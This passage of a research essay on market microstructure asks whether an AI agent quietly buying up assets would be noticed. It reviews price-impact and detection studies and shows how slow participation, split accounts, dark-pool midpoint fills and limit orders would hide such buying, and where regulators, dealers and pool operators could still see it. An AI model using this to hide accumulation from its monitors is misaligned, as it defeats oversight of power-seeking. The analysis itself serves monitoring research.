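Francesco Capponi and Rama Cont argued in 2019 that the √Q law could arise without any price impact, because larger orders take longer to execute and random price moves grow with the square root of time. Bucci and colleagues replied that random moves would average out over many orders, leaving the impact. In their data, the variance of the price change grew with duration, as expected for a random walk, but the average change in the direction of the order grew with order size and hardly at all with duration.

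Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the typical size of an investor's impact from the unpredictability of prices. Traders who spot a predictable pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears, so price changes are close to uncorrelated. Bonart assumes this would be true of the price both with and without a given investor in the market. If the investor's trades are unrelated to news, the investor's impact, which is the difference between these two prices, must also be a sum of uncorrelated steps. The variances of uncorrelated steps add, so the variance of the impact is proportional to the number of trades, and its typical size is proportional to the square root of that number.

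By Bonart's estimate, a trader with 1–2% of daily volume moves the price by about a quarter of one day's volatility after a week and about one day's volatility after three months. In a stock with 2% daily volatility, that is a mispricing of up to 2%, compared with an ordinary price move of about 16% over three months.

This account suggests that a market could adapt to a persistent buyer without anybody identifying it. But Bonart restricts the argument to settled trading strategies whose statistics the market has had time to learn, so it would not cover an AI agent that suddenly starts accumulating something. The doubt that Bouchaud and colleagues raised about matching anonymous trades to their senders applies here too. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2026), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, write that there is no consensus on why the law holds. The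 √φ result needs only the measured law, so it holds whichever explanation is right.

### Many accounts, one impact

Because impact grows more slowly than order size, the combined impact of several simultaneous orders isn't obvious. Suppose 100 accounts each buy 1,000 shares of the invented company on the same day. One of these orders alone would move the price by about 0.063%. If their impacts added up, the total would be 6.3%, ten times the impact of a single order for 100,000 shares.

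Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied this with 7.7 million metaorders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. They fitted a formula that can vary between two extremes. In the first, each order has its own square-root impact and the impacts add up. In the second, buy and sell volumes are netted and the square root applies to the net volume. The data favoured the second. Price impact therefore depends on the net order flow, not on how it is divided among investors, so the 100 accounts together move the price by 0.63%, the same as one buyer.

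Dividing an order among accounts or copies of an AI system therefore doesn't reduce its total price impact, though it may make the order harder to attribute. The same is true when copies reach the same decision without communicating, since a thousand small orders in one direction move the price as much as one large order of the same total size. However, this is an inference from data on ordinary investors. The database did not link orders that one investor had sent through different brokers, so researchers could not test deliberate splitting directly. Exceptions are also possible in Bonart's theory, where the impact of a combined strategy can depend on the order in which the market got used to its parts.

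Co-impact can also mislead an observer. Funds often buy the same stocks on the same days, and in these data even tiny orders came with a noticeable average price rise, because other orders in the same direction were executing at the same time. A person who watches one suspected buyer while the price climbs may be measuring the combined effect of many buyers. Even the net flow of all the recorded metaorders, about 5% of market volume, explained only about a third of one percent of the variance in daily price changes.

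### After the buying stops

Once a metaorder ends, the price drifts partway back. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2019), Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues followed prices after about eight million US metaorders. On average, two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the close of the same day, and four-fifths of that remained at the next day's close. After about 50 trading days, the impact seemed to settle near a third of the peak. The 0.63% rise from the 100,000-share order would shrink to 0.42% by the first close, 0.34% a day later and 0.21% after about ten weeks.

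Investors often continue buying for days or weeks, and their new orders hold the price up and mask the decay of the earlier orders' impact. To correct for this, Bucci and colleagues separated the overlapping orders statistically, but the remaining uncertainty is large. When they fitted a different decay curve, the estimated final impact was zero, plus or minus 19% of the first day's level.

The final level also depends on why people bought. If they bought because they correctly expected a rise, the price need not fall back. Xavier Brokmann and colleagues studied the trades of one fund, Capital Fund Management, whose forecasts they knew. After they removed the price movement that the fund had predicted, only about 15% of the initial impact was left after 15 days. The impact of a resource gatherer with no view about value should behave similarly, so it would be faint during the buying and then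 mostly disappear.

### Outside the measured range

Most of the evidence for the law comes from orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Bucci and colleagues found that impact levelled off or even declined for larger orders. They suspect this is an artefact of investors' tendency to buy more when the price happens to be falling and stop when it rises. Maitrier and colleagues saw a similar levelling in metaorders with more than about 50 child orders, and suggest that the market may have detected these metaorders, which would attract sellers.

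Other curves also fit, such as the logarithm of size and participation rate that *Beyond the square root* (2014) uses to describe the impact of several million US metaorders. A logarithm and a square root can look much alike inside the measured range, but a logarithm flattens faster, so it predicts less impact for huge orders. The Tokyo metaorders typically lasted between a few minutes and an hour and a half. Months of quiet accumulation, which would most worry someone monitoring an AI for power-seeking, are far outside the range of these data.

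### Sustained buying

A separate line of research looks at price impact over months and quarters. According to Bouchaud, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that buying a dollar's worth of a company's shares and keeping up the buying pressure raises the total value of its shares by about one dollar, even when the buyer has no special information. For the stock market as a whole, they estimated a rise of about five dollars. In models with fully rational investors, the figure is near one cent.

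Gabaix and Koijen call such markets inelastic. The multiplier of five can arise, for example, if every share belongs to a fund that must keep 80% of its assets in shares and 20% in bonds. When a newcomer buys a dollar's worth of shares from the fund with bonds, the fund is left a dollar short of its target for shares. Each dollar that its remaining shares gain in value also raises the target by 80 cents, so the gap closes by only 20 cents. The shares must therefore gain five dollars in value to bring the fund back to 80%. The effect is smaller for a single stock because investors can swap one company's shares for another's more easily than they can swap shares for bonds.

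A lasting effect of this size seems to clash with impact that fades. Bouchaud's reply is that the two coexist. Investors have prices in mind at which they would sell, and for some weeks they stick to them, which pulls the price back after a large purchase. Gradually they revise these prices towards the new market price, and whatever impact is left at that point becomes permanent. In this theory the fading part follows the square root and the permanent part is proportional to the number of shares bought. The multiplier for one stock is

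$$M=\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{T_m}}\cdot\frac{C}{V}$$

where C is the company's market value, V its daily trading volume in dollars and T_m the investors' memory in days. For a volatility of 2.5%, a market value of 200 days' volume and a memory of 20 days, this gives about 0.6. (Bouchaud's own arithmetic gives about 1, apparently because it leaves out the factor of one half.) The memory time is a guess, so the agreement with Gabaix and Koijen is only rough.

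The table below compares the two laws for the invented company, assuming it has 200 million shares worth $10 billion in total. All the square-root figures after the first row are extrapolations.

| Stake bought | Days of total volume | Square-root law, at the peak | Multiplier of one, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.63% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.8% | 1% |
| 5% | 10 | 6.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 40 | 12.6% | 20% |

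For the smallest stake, the lasting effect is less than a tenth of the peak, which is too small for the decay studies to detect, so their results don't contradict Gabaix and Koijen. For a 5% stake, the price would end up about 2% higher if the square-root impact faded to a third of its peak, but 5% higher with a multiplier of one. For a 20% stake, the lasting effect exceeds the square-root peak. An agent that put $2 billion into this company would drive up the price it paid and get about 18% of the shares instead of 20%.

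Even a larger effect may be hard to see. Buying a 5% stake at a tenth of all trading takes 100 trading days. This stock would ordinarily move about 20% in that time, so a lasting 5% rise is a quarter of one standard deviation. A 20% stake takes 400 days and shifts the price by half a standard deviation. Unlike the square-root trace, this one grows with the stake and remains after the buying ends. Bouchaud expects it to weaken over more than about five years as prices return towards the company's underlying value, though he doubts anyone will be able to measure this.

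## Whether an order can be spotted while it runs

Exchanges publish each trade, usually without names, and an outsider can generally work out whether the buyer or the seller started it. A large buyer keeps adding purchases to this record, so someone who compares the trades started by buyers with those started by sellers might notice the buyer even when the price doesn't reveal them.

### Counting buys and sells

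Bouchaud and colleagues worked out roughly how many trades such an observer needs to see. Score each trade +1 if a buyer started it and −1 if a seller did. A metaorder that makes up a share φ of all trades adds φn to the total over n trades. Everybody else's trades add a random amount, which may be positive or negative. The metaorder starts to show when its own contribution is as large as the typical size of that random amount:

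$$(\varphi n)^2 = n + C_0\,n^{2-\gamma}$$

The left side is the square of the metaorder's contribution, and the right side is the variance of the background. If other people's trades were independent and equally likely to be buys or sells, the variance would be n. But buys tend to follow buys, and sells follow sells. The correlation between two trades that are ℓ trades apart is about C₀ℓ^(−γ), where C₀ is its strength and γ sets how fast it fades. Summing this over all pairs of trades gives the extra term C₀n^(2−γ). Typical values are about ½ for γ and 0.01 to 0.1 for C₀. The formula drops constant factors, so it gives only order-of-magnitude estimates.

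Background trading is correlated largely because other investors are splitting their orders too, so a hidden buyer usually trades among other hidden buyers and sellers. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 institutional orders in Finnish index stocks in 2007. While an average order was being executed, other large orders in the opposite direction made up 17.3% of market volume, and those in the same direction made up 8.2%.

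Bouchaud and colleagues give two examples, both with γ = ½. In the first, the metaorder makes up 10% of trades and C₀ is 0.01. After 100 trades, the metaorder has made ten purchases, which is about the typical gap between heads and tails in 100 coin flips. The correlation hardly matters over so few trades.

In the second example, the metaorder makes up 1% of trades and C₀ is 0.1. The observer needs about a million trades, of which 10,000 are the metaorder's purchases. If the trades were independent coin flips, the typical imbalance over a million of them would be only 1,000, but the correlation raises it to 10,000.

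These examples change both the metaorder's share of trading and the strength of the background correlation. Solving the equation for all four combinations shows that the share matters more. Cutting it from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of trades needed by about 240 if the background correlation is weak and by about 3,900 if it is strong.

### From trades to days

How long this takes depends on how often the stock trades. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) covers Swedish index stocks in which about 5,500 trades took place during an average institutional order lasting 4.26 hours. That is roughly 1,300 trades an hour, or 11,000 in an 8.5-hour trading day. The table uses this rate for a busy stock and assumes 500 trades a day for a quiet one.

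| Metaorder's share of trades | C₀ | Trades needed | Metaorder's own trades by then | Busy stock | Quiet stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 110 | 11 | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10% | 0.1 | 260 | 26 | 12 minutes | 4½ hours |
| 1% | 0.01 | 26,000 | 260 | 2½ days | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1,020,000 | 10,200 | 4 months | 8 years |

In the invented company from the earlier sections, at 200 shares per trade, an agent in the first row would own 2,200 shares, worth $110,000, when it reached the threshold. An agent in the last row would own about two million shares, worth $102 million, or 1% of the company. Trading slowly hardly reduces an order's average price impact, but it makes the order far harder to find in trade records.

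The threshold of one standard deviation is also lenient. Even with no metaorder present, the background would exceed it on the buying side about one time in six, so someone watching thousands of stocks would get constant false alarms. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the observer would need about 1,200 trades in the first row, or just under an hour in the busy stock, and 81 million trades in the last row, or 29 years. No company's trading stays the same for that long, so in practice this method could not detect a 1% buyer in a strongly correlated market.

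### What the formula leaves out

The calculation uses only the signs of trades. Bouchaud and colleagues note that real observers can also use the timing and size of orders, and traces of which venue or broker handled them. An algorithm that sends 200 shares every 30 seconds would be easy to find however small its share of volume. They think such clues could improve detection substantially, but only to the extent that the metaorder follows regular patterns. Firms design their execution to have few such patterns.

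The formula also assumes that the buyer initiates all of its trades. If the agent places a limit order and waits, a seller initiates the trade, so an observer counts it as a sale. The institutions in the Swedish data used market orders for only about 41% of their trades. A detector that counts signs could miss much of an order filled largely through limit orders, or even get its direction wrong.

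Bouchaud and colleagues report that they repeatedly looked for signs of the market reacting to their own firm's metaorders and "found very little". This is useful evidence because they knew exactly when each order started and ended, which an outsider wouldn't. But it comes from one firm with long experience of trading quietly, and some of the work is unpublished. Other traders may also have noticed the orders but seen no profit in reacting to them.

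### Fast traders in Stockholm

High-frequency traders have the strongest reason to look for hidden orders. These are firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and usually end the day holding little. If they can recognise a large order, their own trading should change while that order runs.

Van Kervel and Menkveld could check this because the Stockholm exchange revealed at the end of each day which member firms had traded with whom. They combined these records with the private trading records of four large institutional investors from January 2011 to March 2013. They joined the investors' trades into 5,136 metaorders, which averaged $2.2 million, or 3.9% of a day's volume, and followed the combined position of ten large high-frequency firms during each one.

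In the first seven hours of an institution's buying, the fast traders were net sellers, by roughly $20,000 on average. If the order was still running after that, they started buying too, and after about 20 trading hours they had bought around $300,000 more than they had sold. Only about a sixth of the buy orders lasted long enough for this switch to show up clearly.

To test whether the fast traders were just following the market, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order to a period with similar volume, volatility, returns and order imbalance in which none of the four institutions was trading the stock. The fast traders sold into rising prices in those periods as well, but they didn't later switch to buying. The contrast was weaker for institutional sell orders. Other institutions may have been trading in the matched periods, which would make the real difference larger than the measured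 one.

Seven hours is about 9,000 trades at the rate above. The institutions made 2.8% of the trades while their orders ran. For that share, the detection formula gives a detection time of about an hour and a half if C₀ is 0.01 and about fourteen and a half hours if it is 0.1. The observed delay falls inside this range, which suggests the formula is not wildly wrong for ordinary institutional orders. The check is loose, though, because the range is wide and the fast traders surely used more than trade signs.

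Orders cost institutions more when fast traders noticed them. When the fast traders' buying alongside an order was one standard deviation higher, the institution paid about $4,480 more, compared with an average cost of $4,294. These are correlations, and van Kervel and Menkveld warn that the causation could partly run the other way, since an order that moves the price a lot is easier to spot. They also found that the institutions cut their share of trading from about 20% to 10% after the fast traders switched sides. They interpret this as investors realizing they had been detected, though an order that is nearly finished might slow down anyway.

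Van Kervel and Menkveld sorted the orders by how far the price had moved 24 hours after the last trade, to measure how much each investor had known. The fast traders built up clear positions only alongside the most informed third. An agent that wants the shares for their own sake and knows nothing special about their value would look more like the other two-thirds. Fast traders may not recognise such an order, or may recognise it but have no reason to join in, so an observer who waits for them to react would probably miss it.

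That observer would also have less information today, because in March 2014 the exchange let members choose whether to show their names on trades, and many high-frequency firms opted out.

### A fee on messages in Canada

On April 1, 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders according to how many messages, such as new orders and cancellations, they sent to exchanges. This affected high-frequency traders most, and their daily messages fell by about 20%. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used the change to test whether high-frequency traders make large orders more expensive. They identified 1.2 million large institutional trades in about 60 billion order records from January 2012 to June 2013, which included a code for each trader.

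After the fee took effect, the price impact of these trades fell by about 15%. It fell by 28% for the investors whose past trades had been most profitable, while the fall for the others was small and less certain. But bid-ask spreads widened, which added about three basis points (hundredths of a percent) to the cost of every order. As a result, orders below about $2 million cost more than before, and larger ones cost less.

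Fast traders' reactions to large orders account for some of the orders' price impact, but these traders can react without detecting the order. A high-frequency firm that has just sold shares to a large buyer wants to buy them back quickly to reduce its risk, so it competes with the buyer even if it doesn't know that a metaorder exists. These firms normally undid about 22% of a position within 15 minutes, compared with about 32% while an institutional order was running. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of the competition to this ordinary inventory management and one-third to back-running, which means trading on what the order flow has revealed.

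They also found public data that helped predict when a large institutional trade was under way: past returns, the balance of buying and selling, and the balance of waiting limit orders. The fast traders' positions moved with these predictions. Similar clues may explain the Nasdaq results in Hirschey's *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (2021). When high-frequency traders bought aggressively in one second, other investors tended to buy aggressively over the next thirty seconds. Faster reactions to news did not explain this link, which was stronger when other investors found it harder to disguise their orders. Some high-frequency firms were consistently better than others at predicting these trades.

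Thirty seconds is far shorter than the seven hours in Stockholm, but predicting that somebody will buy in the next half-minute is easier than recognising one investor's order. Hirschey measured buying by everyone, including small private investors, except high-frequency traders. A firm could profit from such predictions without learning that a particular agent was accumulating shares.

### When a dealer sees the broker

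Detection is much quicker when orders aren't anonymous. Instead of using an exchange, brokers sometimes send pieces of a client's order directly to electronic liquidity providers, trading firms that fill orders from their own holdings. The provider then knows which broker sent each piece.

Battalio, Hatch and Sağlam (2024), in *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers*, found that the pieces of an order sent to these dealers traded at better prices, but the whole order cost more. They conclude that the dealers detect the parent order (the full order that was split into pieces) "very quickly". The broker apparently saved exchange fees on each piece at the client's expense.

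Their online appendix, *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to ELPs*, analyses 20,335 parent orders. At low exposure, each additional percent of an order's trades sent to these dealers was associated with about 0.94 basis points of extra cost. Above the median exposure, the increase was only about 0.25 basis points. This is what one would expect if the first few trades revealed most of the information.

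Brokers might have sent the dealers the orders that were going to be expensive anyway. To address this, Battalio and his co-authors took 915 orders from clients who had forbidden their broker to use these dealers, and matched them to similar orders from other clients. Less than 7% of the trades in the matched orders went to the dealers. The researchers found a similar relationship in data that a journalist had obtained, through a public records request, on trades by Colorado's public pension fund. That check is weaker because the fund sent these dealers only 0.1% of its trades on average.

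The result means that if an AI agent traded through a broker, a few dealers could learn of a large order within a handful of trades, while the public record still showed nothing. The dealers would know the broker but not necessarily the client, and they would have no duty to work out why the client was buying. Somebody monitoring the agent would have to ask the dealers or the broker to learn of the order.

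### Announced and hidden orders on Hyperliquid

Fast traders raise the cost of hidden orders, so announcing an order may be cheaper. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* has by far the largest dataset on this, comparing 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones in 199 Hyperliquid markets between July 2025 and March 2026. When a trader announces an order, the exchange splits it into small market orders and places one every 30 seconds, for five minutes to 24 hours.

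Among orders of similar duration and participation rate, announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points less than hidden ones by the time they finished. Their lasting impact was also about 5 basis points smaller, a reduction of around two-fifths. Other traders mostly didn't exploit the announcements. Their share of aggressive trading in the same direction as the announced order fell by 1.4 percentage points, and more orders appeared in the book to fill it.

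Announcing may not have caused the difference, because traders choose whether to announce. About 93% of the hidden orders came from traders who never announced any, and these traders may have known more about where prices were heading. Comparing orders by the same trader removes some of this problem, and in that comparison the announced orders had about 7 basis points less lasting impact on the price. But a trader who uses both kinds of order could still announce only those that aren't based on private information. The 10 basis points therefore combine any saving from announcing with any difference in what the two groups of traders knew.

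Even if hiding accounted for all ten basis points, it would add only $1 to every $1,000 spent, or at most about $2 million for an agent spending $2 billion. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the median hidden order was about $8,500 and much larger orders could cost more to hide. Still, a cost of this size would hardly deter a buyer who valued secrecy at all.

When a hidden order ran for more than about 23 minutes, the order book gradually filled up on the side the trader needed, probably because others noticed the same address trading repeatedly. Being noticed here seems to have attracted sellers to a buyer, much as an announcement does.

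On average, traders executed 17% of a hidden order in the first twentieth of its duration and 18% in the last, whereas an even schedule would execute 5% in each. This pattern resembles the opening and closing blocks in Obizhaeva and Wang's model. An AI agent that optimised its schedule this way would trade like other traders, so a monitor can't treat a near-optimal schedule as a sign of an unusual buyer.

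### Reconstructing orders afterwards

Every study above that compares hidden orders had some label connecting the trades. Hyperliquid has public addresses, the Canadian regulator has codes for traders, and the Swedish institutions handed over their own records. With such labels, finding a metaorder afterwards is mostly a matter of sorting the trades by account, joining those in the same direction and picking a rule for when one order ends and the next begins. The exact rule may not matter much, since the main Hyperliquid results held whether the pause that ended an order was 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes.

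A regulator can add up an account's purchases however well the buyer disguised the order from the market. An agent that kept to 1% of trading for a year would be nearly invisible in the anonymous record, but the regulator would see its account's total at once. The regulator would still need a reason to look at that account and a sense of how much buying was normal for it.

The label also has to cover all of the buyer's trading. Van Kervel and Menkveld note that investors often use several brokers, so records that track each client at each broker separately can show one order as several. On Hyperliquid, a trader can open several addresses. The exchange reports which addresses are sub-accounts of the same master account, but the public record doesn't link addresses that a trader has kept separate. Traders have one reason not to split their trading this way, since fees fall as an account's volume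 rises, but an agent willing to pay for secrecy could pay the higher fees.

Without labels, accurately identifying real metaorders in the order flow is "all but impossible", according to Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*. They still studied price impact using only public trades, by constructing synthetic metaorders.

Maitrier and his co-authors take all of a day's market orders in one stock and assign each at random to one of, say, 20 invented traders. Whenever an invented trader has several buys or several sells in a row, they treat those trades as a synthetic metaorder and measure how far the price moved between the first and the last. They did this for futures on a European share index and for seven Paris stocks, generating about three million synthetic metaorders for each stock.

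The results matched those for real metaorders. Average impact followed the square-root law, with a constant near 0.5. It rose steeply at first and then more slowly during the order, and faded afterwards at about the rate measured for real orders. When Maitrier and his co-authors randomly flipped trades between buys and sells, the impact vanished, so the match isn't just an effect of volatility.

Invented buyers can have realistic price impact. Suppose ten investors are buying the same stock at once, and we randomly assign their trades to ten invented buyers. Each invented buyer now has a string of purchases made while the price was rising. The average rise per string is about the same as for the real investors, even though no string belongs to any of them. Trades are anonymous, so the average price response can't depend much on who sent which one, and shuffling the senders leaves it intact.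 Maitrier and his co-authors say they don't yet have a full theoretical explanation, and the number of invented traders may need tuning for thinly traded assets.

The method is useful for estimating how much a purchase of a given size would move the price, but it can't find the purchaser. It would produce millions of plausible metaorders even in a market with no large buyer. Realistic impact curves are therefore not enough to show that software can detect hidden accumulation from public trades. A fair test would run the software on anonymous trades from a market where somebody holds the account labels, and count how often the trades it groups together came from the same account.

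## What dark pools, split venues and dealer markets conceal

The public record of trades combines reports from many places. By 2009 the United States had about 10 exchanges, 32 dark pools and more than 200 brokers and dealers that could fill orders themselves, according to *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2014). A dark pool is a trading venue that doesn't display orders before it matches them, which helps hide what a buyer intends to do. It hides completed purchases much less well, because dark trades in US-listed stocks still enter the public record, normally within seconds.

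### One order, four routes

Suppose the agent wants 10,000 shares of the invented company, which are worth $500,000 and equal 1% of a day's volume. The agent's broker has four main ways to buy them.

| Route | Who sees the order beforehand | What the public sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed order on an exchange | Everyone, but without the buyer's name | Price, size and exchange, almost at once |
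| Dark pool | The broker and the pool's operator | Price and size within 10 seconds |
| Wholesaler | The broker and the wholesaler | Price and size within 10 seconds |
| Negotiated block | The broker and anyone it approaches | One large trade within 10 seconds |

A typical dark pool matches buyers with sellers at the midpoint of the best exchange prices, here $50.00. The agent's order can wait there all day. If no seller turns up, the public never learns that the order existed. (Exchanges accept hidden orders too. These accounted for 11.44% of US volume in April 2026, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, a monthly count by a brokerage firm.)

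A wholesaler is a trading firm that fills orders from retail brokers, usually out of its own holdings. It learns of a buy order immediately because it is the seller. To negotiate a block trade, a broker contacts institutions that might own the shares, and each call tells one more person that somebody wants to buy. A completed block of 10,000 shares also stands out, because the average off-exchange trade was 156.6 shares in April 2026, a record low, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026).

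A notice in the Federal Register (2025) restates that brokers must report all off-exchange trades in listed stocks to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. The deadline is 10 seconds while FINRA's reporting systems are open, and FINRA's *Reporting of Information Relating to OTC Trades in NMS Stocks* (2016) forbids a dark pool to tell its other subscribers about a trade any earlier. According to its *OTC transparency website user guide* (2019), FINRA also publishes how much of each stock each dark pool traded, two weeks later for the largest stocks and four weeks later for the rest, but neither these figures nor the trade reports name the buyer.

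The public still learns less from a dark trade than from an exchange trade. According to *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015), the public can't see when the order arrived, how large it originally was, whether the trader revised its price, or which venue filled it. The trade's direction is often unclear too, because observers usually guess whether the buyer or the seller started a trade by checking whether it happened at the bid or the ask, and a midpoint trade happens at neither. In August 2026, 24.62% of off-exchange volume traded at the midpoint, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026). That is about 12% of all US volume.

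This weakens the method of counting buys and sells. If half of the agent's purchases fill at the midpoint and the observer has to discard all midpoint trades, the agent's share of the remaining trades falls by a little less than half. Under the detection formula of Bouchaud and colleagues, the observer then needs roughly three to ten times as many usable trades to detect the agent, depending on how strongly other people's trades are correlated.

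### How much trading happens off the exchanges

Off-exchange trading passed half of US share volume for the first time in 2025, reaching 50.6%, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). Rosenblatt puts dark pools at 17.74% of total volume that year, or about a third of off-exchange trading. The other off-exchange trades were mostly retail orders that wholesalers filled, blocks that brokers arranged by hand or sold from their own holdings, and trades at the closing price.

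Other counts of dark pools are much lower because they define them more narrowly. Cboe, an exchange operator, counts only alternative trading systems (ATSs), the legal category for most venues that match orders from many traders. These handled 18.7% of off-exchange volume in 2025, or about 9.5% of all volume. Liquidnet, an ATS operator, puts them at 12%. Rosenblatt also includes single-dealer platforms, where one trading firm fills every order itself, and these probably account for most of the remaining gap.

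The definition matters to a buyer who wants to stay hidden. On a single-dealer platform, a professional trading firm takes the other side of every trade. Battalio and his co-authors found that such firms detect a large order very quickly when they can see which broker is sending it. A large part of the 18%, perhaps nearly half, may therefore be hidden from the public but not from the traders best placed to recognise a big buyer.

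Early in 2026, trading moved back towards exchanges. The trading firm Virtu (2026) reported that the off-exchange share fell from 47.8% in February to 46.6% in March, its lowest since June 2024, then recovered to 48.9% in April. It reached 50.1% in July, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), and Rosenblatt recorded a further gain of 0.39 percentage points in August.

The dip came mainly from retail trading. Rosenblatt reported that wholesalers' share of the market fell to a six-year low in the first quarter. Dark pools held up better, with 18.37% of volume in Rosenblatt's January count, 17.49% in March and a record 19.08% in April. Similarly, Liquidnet's figures show ATSs rising from 12% to 14% of the market while other off-exchange trading fell from 38% to 34%.

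All of these percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. In February the three largest exchange companies, which own the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe, handled 45.1% of US trading by number of shares but 51.2% by value, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026). This suggests that low-priced stocks trade off-exchange more often than high-priced ones, so the off-exchange percentage is probably smaller when measured in dollars.

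Official totals can be badly wrong where reporting is looser. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority concluded in 2026 that dark trading in London may be up to three times greater in value than official data show (Holloway, 2026, *London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds*). The undercounted trades went through banks and other private channels at prices taken from the London Stock Exchange.

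### Why informed traders may prefer the exchange

Zhu argued that many traders with private information would rather use an exchange, despite the secrecy of a dark pool, because the pool can't guarantee that an order will trade. When customers want to buy more than others want to sell, a pool that only matches customers leaves the surplus unfilled, while market makers on an exchange absorb it at a price.

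Suppose ordinary traders send a dark pool orders to buy 10,000 shares and to sell 10,000. Informed traders know good news is coming, so they add orders to buy another 10,000. The pool now has orders to buy 20,000 shares and to sell 10,000. All the sell orders trade, but only half of the buy orders do. On a day with bad news, the reverse happens. Informed orders are always on the crowded side and fill half the time. Ordinary orders are equally likely to be on either side, so they fill three-quarters of the time on average.

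An informed trader whose dark pool order isn't filled has to go to the exchange later, perhaps after the price has moved. Zhu therefore predicts that dark pools attract mostly uninformed traders, and that exchange prices become more accurate because a larger share of the traders left there are informed. He described the pool to MIT News as "a screening device that siphons off uninformed traders". The effect is weaker when private information stays valuable for longer, because informed traders then lose less by waiting.

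An agent that gathers resources with no special view about their value is uninformed in Zhu's sense, and it may be very patient, so it belongs to the group that uses the dark pool in his model. But a large buyer can crowd its own side of the pool, which lowers the fraction of its order that gets filled. In the example, only 10,000 shares are for sale. If the agent joins the ordinary traders and asks for 10,000 shares, it gets about 5,000. If it asks for 90,000, it gets about 9,000.

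Other models give different answers. Zhu notes that Mao Ye earlier modelled a single large informed trader, as Kyle did, and found that a dark pool makes exchange prices less accurate. In that model only the informed trader can choose where to trade. *Understanding the Impacts of Dark Pools on Price Discovery*, by a different Ye (2016), models informed traders who differ in how sure they are. Those with strong signals go to the exchange, those with moderate ones use the dark pool to limit their risk, and those with weak ones don't trade.

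### What the tests found

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested these ideas on the Australian Securities Exchange, whose records identify every dark trade and give order times to the millisecond. They found that dark trades carried less information than exchange trades, as Zhu predicted. Exchange spreads also widened as dark trading grew, because the traders left on the exchange were more likely to have private information.

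Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that a little dark trading did no harm to price efficiency or even improved it, but prices became less efficient once dark trading exceeded about 10% of a stock's dollar volume. They measured negotiated blocks separately and found no such harm, and moderate use of blocks seemed to help. They used instrumental variables to estimate cause and effect, so this is stronger evidence than a plain correlation. Their 10% threshold shouldn't be applied directly to the US, where the off-exchange total includes large numbers of retail orders and negotiated blocks.

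Foley and Putniņš (*Should we be afraid of the dark?*) used new restrictions on dark trading in Canada and Australia as a natural experiment. They found that dark venues where traders can post orders at a range of prices narrowed spreads and made prices more efficient, but they found no consistent effect of this kind for pools that trade only at the midpoint. Halim, Riyanto and colleagues (*How Dark Trading Harms Financial Markets*) found that dark trading in a laboratory market made prices less accurate when only a few participants held the relevant information, but not when it was widely spread.

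These studies mostly test whether prices reflect what a company is worth. None measures how many shares one buyer could accumulate before somebody noticed, and their evidence on that is only indirect. If most dark trades come from traders without private information, another such buyer would look normal there, and other traders would have less reason to study its orders.

### Leaks

A dark pool's secrecy depends on who runs it and who else they let in. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Pipeline, a pool that claimed to admit only investment firms, had filled most of its customers' orders through its own trading affiliate. A year later the SEC charged another operator, eBX, with failing to protect its subscribers' confidential information. Zhu cites both cases. We can't infer from them how common such leaks are, since they are the ones the regulator caught,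 but they do show that a dark pool's operator can see the orders it hides from other traders.

Outsiders can also probe a pool by sending small orders, a practice known as pinging, and watching whether they trade. If one small sell order after another fills immediately, a large buyer is probably waiting. Some venues also send selected traders details of a waiting order to help find a match.

Statistical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that dark pools leak information. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe a study of one US dark pool by Mahendrarajah Nimalendran and Sugata Ray, which found that trading there was associated with wider spreads and greater price impact on the exchanges. Information may have been escaping, or traders may turn to dark pools when exchange trading is already expensive. According to Zhu, other researchers found that institutional orders did better in a pool that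 excluded short-term traders, which suggests that those traders were learning something when they were let in.

Someone trying to detect an AI agent's buying could learn much more from a dark pool's operator than from the pool's public trades. The operator has a record of the whole order, including any part that never traded, and knows which broker sent it.

### Markets where dealers know the customer

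Most bonds, currencies and swaps trade over the counter, with dealers who quote prices to customers. Less is made public about these trades than about share trades. Dealers generally have 15 minutes to report a US corporate bond trade and 60 minutes for a Treasury bond, according to the exam-preparation company CertFuel. Public reports also cap the trade size they show. If the agent bought $50 million of an investment-grade corporate bond in one trade, the public would see only that somebody had traded at least $5 million. US swap rules also allow reporting delays and size caps for large trades.

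Ordinary currency trades have no comprehensive public record. The market is also so large that $2 billion would hardly matter. That is about 0.02% of the roughly $9.6 trillion in daily currency trading that the Bank for International Settlements counted in April 2025.

But the dealer usually knows who the customer is. A customer who asks one dealer for a price has told that dealer what it wants, and one who asks five dealers to get a better price has told all five. The dealer may then buy the same asset elsewhere to cover its position, so other dealers notice the demand even without knowing where it came from. The knowledge is also becoming more concentrated. Filings by US funds and insurers show more of their over-the-counter derivatives business going to five domestic dealers, as Paterakis (2026), in *Supersize me*, reports. (Investors have also used swaps with dealers to build hidden stakes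 in companies.)

### The London Whale

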